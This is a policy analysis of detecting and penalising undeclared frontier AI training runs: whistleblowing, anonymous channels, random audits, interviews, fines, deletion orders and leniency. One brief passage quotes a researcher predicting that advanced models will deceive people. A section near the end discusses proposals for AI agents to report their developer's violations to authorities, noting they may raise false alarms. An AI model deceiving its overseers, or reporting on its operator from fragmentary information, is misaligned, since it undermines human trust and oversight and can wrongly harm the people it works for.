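*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The government pays many medical bills, and an American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. The paper interprets the gap as evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

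These are shares of detected frauds only. In a 2023 study, the same researchers estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected, though each presumably has insiders who know something.

Reporting also harms people's careers. Of the employees in the 2010 study whose names became public, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of their 30 cases. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, though often alongside other motives, such as a grudge. But the cases came from lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample leaves out people who stayed silent and those whose reports led to nothing.

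Under a 2010 law, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions that result from their information. Scher puts the total paid so far at over $2 billion and considers the programme a direct model for finding secret AI projects.

### Evidence from secret weapons programmes

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona until 1985. He secretly photographed an underground plant that extracted plutonium for weapons, and the *Sunday Times* published his account in October 1986. American officials had visited Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s without finding the plant. One technician revealed what inspectors had missed, but only after the plant had been running for about 20 years. Israeli agents abducted him before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

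The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. It had been expanding for more than 15 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its scale. A government can keep a very large project mostly secret for a long time if its employees fear prison and believe they are defending their country.

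The disclosure of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz came much earlier in the project. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the following February, while the plant was still under construction. The group said it had sources inside Iran, but some analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service supplied the information. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

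Building the plant in secret didn't necessarily break Iran's agreement with the IAEA, which at the time required Iran to provide design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors found clearer breaches elsewhere, including undeclared imports of uranium and tests of centrifuges. Similarly, if the law requires notice only when a training run crosses the compute threshold, an employee who reports the run in its first week could be revealing something that is still legal.

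AI companies have less control over their staff than these governments did. Their employees can resign, talk to a lawyer and find another job, so people at a private developer would probably speak up more often than the weapons cases suggest.

### What AI employees have disclosed

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement prohibited revealing that it existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After the press reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from them. The following month, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right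 to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, later said he had warned its board that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets, including model weights. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him over the warning.

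In August 2025, Reuters published parts of a leaked Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In June, a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that his warnings were about xAI's chatbot, Grok.

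The disclosures most relevant to a training gate came in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that more than two dozen sources had told Axios that models under development at OpenAI and Anthropic might be too unsafe ever to release. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) quotes a researcher who predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model from the public while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe".

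So many people speaking at once suggests that q can be much higher than 0.5 percent when staff share a worry. But they described a general danger to a journalist, while an inspector would need to know which cluster was training the model, when the run began and what the company had failed to do.

### Which reports the law protects

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that whistleblower laws tend to protect people only if they report on a topic the law covers and follow its procedure. Suppose a company trains a very large model on its own chips, does nothing obviously dangerous and tells no authority. An engineer who reports the run would have a different legal position under each of the main laws.

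California's SB 53 specifically protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster might not qualify. A protected report must concern a violation of SB 53 or a danger from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the state about a training run before or during it, so a report that the company had not disclosed one would generally not be protected. If California required that disclosure, an older state law that protects any employee who reports a suspected violation would cover the engineer too.

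The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives broader protection and has covered reports of AI Act infringements since 2 August 2026. Before then, the Commission warned that employees who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report an infringement had no legal protection, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* notes. The AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission about training runs above its compute threshold, so the engineer could report a missing notice. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, which might include splitting a run to stay below the threshold. It protects people whose reports turn out to be wrong if they had reasonable grounds for them, which matters because it is disputed whether the Act covers models that a company never sells. But an engineer whom an American company fires in San Francisco might have no recourse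 in a European court.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would ban retaliation against people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". Sayidali and colleagues think its most important feature is that it protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. The engineer's report would qualify if the weights were badly protected or the model posed such a danger. It probably wouldn't qualify if the engineer reported only that the run was large and secret, since no federal law requires developers to declare runs.

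Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, shows no action after the bill was referred to the Senate's health and labour committee that day. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the National Whistleblower Center among 22 groups that have backed it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the unfinished defence bill that may also include the Chip Security Act. The amendment also covers contractors, who do much of the work in data centres.

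All three laws would work better if developers had a clear duty to declare their training runs. The engineer could then check the run against a rule without having to judge how dangerous the model was.

### Channels that don't expose the reporter

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of model providers can use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. So an engineer could send the dates of a training run and later answer questions about which chips it used.

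Encryption doesn't help if the employer can see the employee's screen. Baker and colleagues worry that governments might watch employees closely, so they suggest having the authority run a secure office near the company. The company would regularly send many relevant employees there for visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell which of them had reported something.

Even so, the authority's response can reveal the source. If inspectors arrive a week after a report and only three people knew about the run, the company has three suspects. In Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, the proposed solution is to make some audits random. They measure the protection with a number, δ. Suppose the company uses the record of audits to guess whether a particular person filed a report. Its guesses must satisfy:

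chance of detecting a real report ≤ chance of a false accusation + δ

If δ is 0.1 and the company starts with no idea whether someone reported, the audits can raise its chance of guessing correctly from 50 to at most 55 percent.

The simplest method is to ignore the reports some of the time and choose a company at random. Richter and Kusner prove that with C companies, this has to happen in at least the following share of audits:

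1 − δ × C ÷ (C − 1)

With five developers and a δ of 0.1, the authority would choose a company at random 87.5 percent of the time. It would audit the company with the most reports only 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if it ignored reports. Richter and Kusner's better method adds random noise to a running count of reports about each company and audits the one with the highest total. This works well when one company receives many more reports than the others.

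But no method with this guarantee can respond strongly to a single report, because δ limits how much one report may change the audits, and an undeclared run might produce only one. Since there are few frontier developers, an authority could instead inspect all of them every month and use tips to decide which records to examine. The company would still see which records were requested, so the inspectors should ask for several months of job logs even if the tip concerns one week.

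### Routine interviews and signed statements

Interviews can also reach employees who would never report anything unprompted. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview staff at the plants they visit, as Scher points out. An AI authority could choose the employees itself and interview them without their managers present.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the parts of the company's declarations that relate to their work. This would make it harder for the company to hide violations from them. In the earlier example, only 20 of 200 engineers knew that the run was undeclared. If all 200 saw a list of declared runs, each could notice that their run was missing, and the chance of a report would rise from 10 percent back to 63 percent.

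Asking employees directly should also make them more likely to report, because they would have to lie to an official to hide the run instead of keeping quiet. If each engineer had a 5 percent chance of revealing the run when asked, interviewing 20 of them would have a 64 percent chance of exposing it. That is about the same as the chance that at least one of 200 people would come forward unasked, if each had a 0.5 percent chance of doing so. The company could coach its staff, but not on details that nobody expected to discuss.

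Scher proposes a cheaper measure, signed statements from employees. A useful statement might read, "I know of no training run above 10^25 FLOP since 1 January that is missing from the attached list." If the company chose the signatories, it could pick people who could sign honestly because they knew nothing. The authority should therefore choose them from the staff who allocate chips, run the cluster and pay the bills. A refusal to sign would be a reason to investigate.

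An order from the top can also prompt insiders to report. In May 1973, James Schlesinger, the CIA's director, told all employees to report any activities that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. Their answers filled nearly 700 pages and described illegal wiretaps and surveillance of journalists. Most of these employees had told nobody outside the agency before he asked. An AI company's chief executive could give the same order, but one who had approved a secret training run would have no reason to.

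### Rewards and false reports

An AI programme that copied the SEC's awards would have to pay whistleblowers enough to offset the careers they might lose. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent award would be at most $300,000. Kokotajlo risked more than six times that amount. Beri and Baker recommend paying more than 30 percent unless the sanctions are large. But the award must stay below the sanction, or an employee and the company could arrange a breach, collect the award and split the profit.

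Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. The agency gave awards to 47 people that year, mostly for information from earlier years. Beri and Baker cite critics who say the 30 to 50 employees who handle tips are far too few.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to penalties. Companies that expect to be penalized even when innocent have less reason to comply. A tip should therefore lead to an inquiry, with a penalty only if other evidence confirms it. Tips about training runs are easier to confirm than tips about many kinds of fraud. If someone says that 40,000 chips at a particular site began training on 3 March, officials can check the job log and electricity use for that day before they search anything. The informant's motive matters less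 if the facts can be checked. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample of successful reports had a grudge.

### Protecting trade secrets

A report of an undeclared run needs only the location, the dates and the approximate number of chips. A company may still reasonably fear that an employee will use a whistleblower programme as cover for passing its methods to a rival. Baker and colleagues propose that companies and inspectors agree in advance on what employees may disclose, and that they exclude copies of models, data and code. Employees could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for anything else.

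US trade secret law gives people immunity when they confidentially disclose a secret to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't clearly cover someone who reports a dangerous but legal training run. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, so the two dozen people who spoke to Axios couldn't rely on it. A trusted official channel would also benefit companies, because employees who have one are less likely to take documents to the press.

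### When AI does more of the research

All of these methods depend on having enough people to ask, and Scher notes that frontier companies are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers. If each informed person has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting, cutting the number of informed people on a project from 200 to 50 lowers the chance of a report from 63 to 22 percent. With 10 people, it is about 5 percent. Those who remain are also likely to be senior, with more shares and more responsibility for the decision.

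Baker and colleagues suggest that the law could require AI systems doing engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the plan and could report it. Models might also raise false alarms, because they often see only a fragment of a project and can't easily tell a secret run from one the company has declared elsewhere. A less ambitious rule would require developers to keep the instructions they give to AI agents and the agents' records of their work, which inspectors could search without asking anyone to risk their job. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring employees.

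Some human witnesses would remain even if AI did all the research, because people would still build data centres, replace faulty chips and pay electricity bills. A technician may not know what a cluster is training, but could tell an inspector that 40,000 chips have been running at full capacity since March at a site that the company declared half empty.

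## How large penalties must be when detection is uncertain

An authority will miss some undeclared training runs even with power meters, audits and informants. A company considering hiding a run will weigh what it could gain against the penalty and the chance of having to pay it, a comparison the economist Gary Becker put into a formula in 1968. By that formula, the fines in most current AI laws are far too small to deter a company from hiding a valuable run.

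### Becker's condition

A penalty F deters a breach that would bring a gain g only if:

p × F ≥ g

Here p is the detection probability. The smallest penalty that deters the breach is therefore g ÷ p.

Suppose a law requires a developer to secure its model's weights before a large run, and the work would take three months. The developer could start immediately and not report the run. It expects to earn an extra $500 million by finishing three months sooner. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the penalty has to be at least $2.5 billion to deter the violation. The minimum would be $10 billion if the chance were 5 percent, and $1 billion if it were 50 percent.

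Strictly, p should be the chance that the company pays the penalty, which is lower than the chance that the authority notices the breach. If the authority has a 50 percent chance of noticing the run, a 60 percent chance of then proving the breach and a two-in-three chance of winning in court, p is 20 percent. A clearer definition of a training run, or a duty to keep job logs, can therefore raise p and deter breaches even if the authority doesn't notice more of them.

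In the formula, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. Detecting more offenders requires paying more inspectors, while a legislature can raise a fine by changing a number. Becker's work therefore suggests that a government could save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily.

### What the laws allow

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 million pays for a little over three hours on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could reach the law's compute threshold in 29 days.

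Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty a high ceiling that is likely to encourage compliance. That is plausible for a duty to publish a document, because publishing costs little and anyone can see that the document is missing. It is much less plausible for a false statement about a risk, because the lie could save the company far more than $1 million and outsiders may never discover it. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to declare training runs, so the state couldn't fine a company just for hiding one.

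New York's RAISE Act sets the same $1 million maximum for a first violation and allows $3 million for later ones.

SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, they could reach 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $208 million on H100s at $3 per chip-hour, so the maximum penalty would have been about $21 million for a first violation and $62 million for a later one. Penalties would have grown with the cost of training runs, but a model can be worth many times what its computing cost.

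The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, which would deter a violation that gains $500 million only if p were at least 83 percent. The maximum would be much higher for a developer with a large parent company if the Commission based the fine on the whole group's turnover. Google's parent, Alphabet, had a turnover of about $350 billion in 2024, and 3 percent of that is $10.5 billion. Even a 20 percent chance of paying that much would outweigh the $500 million gain.

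Two bills in Congress would impose daily penalties. One, proposed by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner in September 2026, would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A single violation lasting 180 days would cost at most $45 million. To reach $2.5 billion, it would have to last more than 27 years. The senators tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, but Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*).

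The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would cover a company as soon as it started training a model using more than 10^26 operations. Companies with large enough revenue and AI spending would have to register with a new Commerce Department official and undergo a yearly audit.

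The table applies each maximum to one violation by a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. The daily fines run for 180 days.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters if p is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Schatz and Warner's bill | $45 million | $9 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $180 million | $36 million |
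| EU AI Act | $600 million | $120 million |

A company could commit several violations during one hidden run, which would raise the total penalty. But even ten violations under the FRONTIER Act would cost $1.8 billion, less than the $2.5 billion in the example.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have found that Becker's formula overstates what heavy penalties can do. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment does. Putting police where crime is concentrated tends to reduce it, whereas making long prison sentences even longer has little effect. One explanation is that many offenders care much more about the present than about the twentieth year of a sentence. Many also don't know what the sentence would be.

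Harsher penalties do deter some crime. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for another felony. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that this threat reduced felony arrests in the group by 17 to 20 percent, a modest effect for such a harsh sentence.

These findings apply only partly to companies. An AI developer has lawyers who know the maximum fine, and it plans years ahead, so the size of a penalty should matter more to it than to a burglar. However, the managers who decide to hide a training run may have left before the fine is imposed, and the shareholders will pay it. Becker noted that certainty matters more than severity to people who like taking risks, which may be true of a start-up whose investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to make fortunes.

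Research suggests that companies respond to fines they see regulators impose. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds over the following year, mostly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. However, the mills had to report their own discharges regularly, so violations were much easier to find than a hidden training run would be. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed research on corporate crime in 2016 and found that combinations of measures, such as inspections and penalties, deterred companies more reliably than single measures.

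Curl and Rozenshtein's advice to put certainty first therefore seems sound for AI developers too, though the evidence is weaker than for street crime. There are so few frontier developers that all of them would hear about the first fine. If the authority never fined anyone, they would probably discount the legal maximum, however high it was.

### Why fines can't grow without limit

A company can't pay more than it has. If a start-up has assets of $1 billion, a fine of $2.5 billion deters it no more than a fine of $1 billion would. With a 20 percent chance of detection, its expected loss is at most $200 million, so no fine can deter it from a breach worth $500 million unless the chance of detection rises to at least 50 percent. The amount available to pay a fine may be even smaller if the company has pledged its chips to lenders, who would usually be paid first. A large company could also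 conduct the training run through a subsidiary with few assets.

A law could make the parent company liable, or require a deposit before any large training run. But a $2.5 billion deposit would exclude smaller developers, even honest ones, and give incumbents the advantage that Andreessen Horowitz warns about.

Courts may also reject a huge fine for a failure to report. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The money was lawful, and he could legally have taken it abroad if he had declared it. The government wanted all of it, but the Supreme Court ruled that this would be grossly disproportionate to the offence and therefore an unconstitutional fine. The Court hasn't decided whether companies have the same protection. If they do, a developer could argue that its training run was also lawful apart from the missing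 notice. Lawmakers could strengthen the government's position by stating in the law why the notice matters and basing the fine on the company's gain.

Officials often ask for much less than the maximum fine. The EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large online platforms, and President Trump then threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. The law allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, so Google's was less than 3 percent of the maximum. If the Commission imposed the same proportion of the maximum under the AI Act, the developer with a turnover of $20 billion would pay less than $18 million.

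Some developers may care more about being first than about money. If a company believes a three-month lead could decide who dominates the industry, it might value that lead at $50 billion. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to be $250 billion. A penalty measured in time would suit this case better. To deter a company from breaking the rules to gain 90 days, a suspension would have to last 90 ÷ 0.2 = 450 days. Rivals would keep working during the suspension, so the company would lose the lead it had gained.

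### Deleting the model

An authority could also order the company to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained such orders in privacy cases. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms developed with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The FTC reasoned that a company shouldn't keep what it made by breaking the law, and that reasoning would apply at least as well to a model from an illegal training run.

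Deleting the model can deter a company more than a fine because the model may be worth much more than the company gained by cheating. Suppose the model from the hidden run is worth $5 billion when training ends. A 20 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $1 billion, twice the $500 million gain. If the authority finds the run a year later, newer models may have reduced the model's value to $500 million. The expected loss is then only $100 million, so the company would still profit on average.

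Deletion is also hard to verify. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes and fit on one portable drive, so inspectors could check the company's servers but couldn't prove that nobody had kept a copy. A deletion order would also have to cover checkpoints and smaller models trained to imitate the original. Even then, the company might already have used the model to build its successor, and its engineers would remember what they had learned.

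A judge may be reluctant to destroy a $5 billion model over a missing form, especially if hospitals and businesses have started using it. The authority could instead prohibit all use of the model until the developer met the requirement it had skipped, and then for a further period as a penalty. Inspectors could enforce this by checking the job logs, and the order would be easy to reverse if the authority turned out to be wrong.

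### Losing customers, chips or freedom

The EU can already take a model off its market, and several American proposals would give Washington similar powers. A draft from Senate negotiators would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). These powers are meant for dangerous models, so a company that hid the training of a model nobody considered dangerous might not have to fear them.

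The FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating a power to stop training. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would have to lift either as soon as the risk had passed. The Secretary therefore could not impose the 450-day suspension in the earlier example as a punishment. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

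Cutting off a company's supplies can hurt it within weeks. In April 2018, the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had violated export controls and then made false statements to officials. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its leadership. A ban on new chips could be just as serious for an AI developer. But the ZTE ban was so severe that the government didn't keep it in place for long, and officials might be even less willing to cripple an American company they consider essential to competing with China.

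Personal penalties can deter the managers who make the decision. A manager might earn an extra $2 million from an early release, far less than the company would, so a much smaller penalty could outweigh the manager's gain. Managers also can't have someone else serve a prison sentence for them. After the Volkswagen fraud, an American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a manager at the company, to seven years. However, prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and executives can avoid written evidence by giving vague instructions. The threat of prison may also make engineers less willing to talk to inspectors, unless the law protects junior staff who cooperate.

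*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. The bill might have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it addresses harm that an agent causes, and an undeclared run may never cause any.

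### Fines for refusing information

When a company refuses to hand over its job logs, the authority knows immediately. The probability of detecting the refusal itself, p, is close to 100 percent, so the fine only has to exceed what the company gains by refusing.

A company would refuse to hand over logs that prove a breach with a $600 million fine if the fine for refusing were only $10 million. The EU avoids this problem by setting the same maximum fine for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation as for other breaches by a provider of a general-purpose model.

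False answers are harder to punish because the authority first has to discover that they are false. A company might therefore appear to comply but send an altered log, which the authority could detect only by checking it against other companies' records.

### Lower penalties for companies that confess

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a government can lower penalties for offenders who report themselves without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine for hiding a training run is $2.5 billion and the chance of detection is 20 percent, so a company that stays silent would pay $500 million on average. If companies that confess pay $490 million, a company that has already hidden a run does slightly better by confessing. A company still deciding whether to hide one faces almost the same expected fine as before.

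The authority doesn't have to investigate companies that confess, so it can spend more time looking for those that stay silent. If this raises p from 20 to 25 percent, the expected cost of staying silent increases to $625 million. The lower penalty for confessing would then lead more companies to obey the law.

Too large a discount for confessing can make violations profitable. If confessing cost only $100 million, a company could hide the run, gain $500 million, confess and keep $400 million. The EPA's policy on companies that find their own environmental violations addresses this. If a company discloses a violation within 21 days, fixes it and meets several other conditions, the agency waives the punitive part of the penalty but can still collect whatever the company gained.

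An AI law could give a larger penalty discount to a company that confesses before its training run ends, because the company hasn't yet gained much. An honest developer that discovers in week six that its run will cross the compute threshold after all should be able to file a late notice without a fine. Otherwise, a daily penalty gives it a reason to stay silent, since the fine it would face for confessing grows every day. The authority should refuse the discount once it has begun asking about the run, or companies will wait to see whether anyone notices.

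The best-known programme of this kind is for cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member that confesses and meets its conditions. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Members have a strong reason to confess quickly, because only the first is protected and another could confess at any time. A developer that hides a training run without other developers has no such partner, but it may have had help from a cloud provider, a chip dealer or a builder. A law could promise immunity to whichever of them reported the run first.

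Leniency for companies that report their own violations also depends on a serious penalty for staying silent. If the maximum penalty is $1 million and the chance of detection is 20 percent, silence costs $200,000 on average, and a company with $500 million at stake would have little interest in a reduced penalty.

### A hidden run compared with a public release

If a company releases a model without a required review, the chance of detection is close to 100 percent, so a fine slightly above the company's gain is enough to deter it. For a gain of $500 million, the EU's maximum fine of $600 million would work. For a hidden training run with the same gain and a 20 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion, which is more than four times that maximum.

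Daily fines also suit public releases if the fine exceeds the daily profit. A company whose model earns $5 million a day could treat a $250,000 daily fine as a 5 percent tax. Warner's separate Secure A.I. Development Act would require companies to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency their weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fine for failing to comply at no less than $100,000 for each day the model remains available. That daily fine might never begin if a company used the model only internally.

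For a hidden run, the necessary fine depends heavily on when the authority finds it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the authority has about a 66 percent chance of spotting a three-month run before it ends. If the authority can't act until the run is over and the company keeps its $500 million gain, the fine has to be about $760 million. If it can stop the run as soon as it finds it, the company makes the gain only in the other 34 percent of cases:

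0.66 × F ≥ 0.34 × $500 million

The required fine is then only about $260 million. The EU's maximum fine would be enough in this case but not in the other, even though the authority is equally likely to find the run in both. The power to stop a run would therefore reduce the required fine by about $500 million here, but the Commission's express powers to restrict or withdraw a model apply to its availability on the market, not its training.
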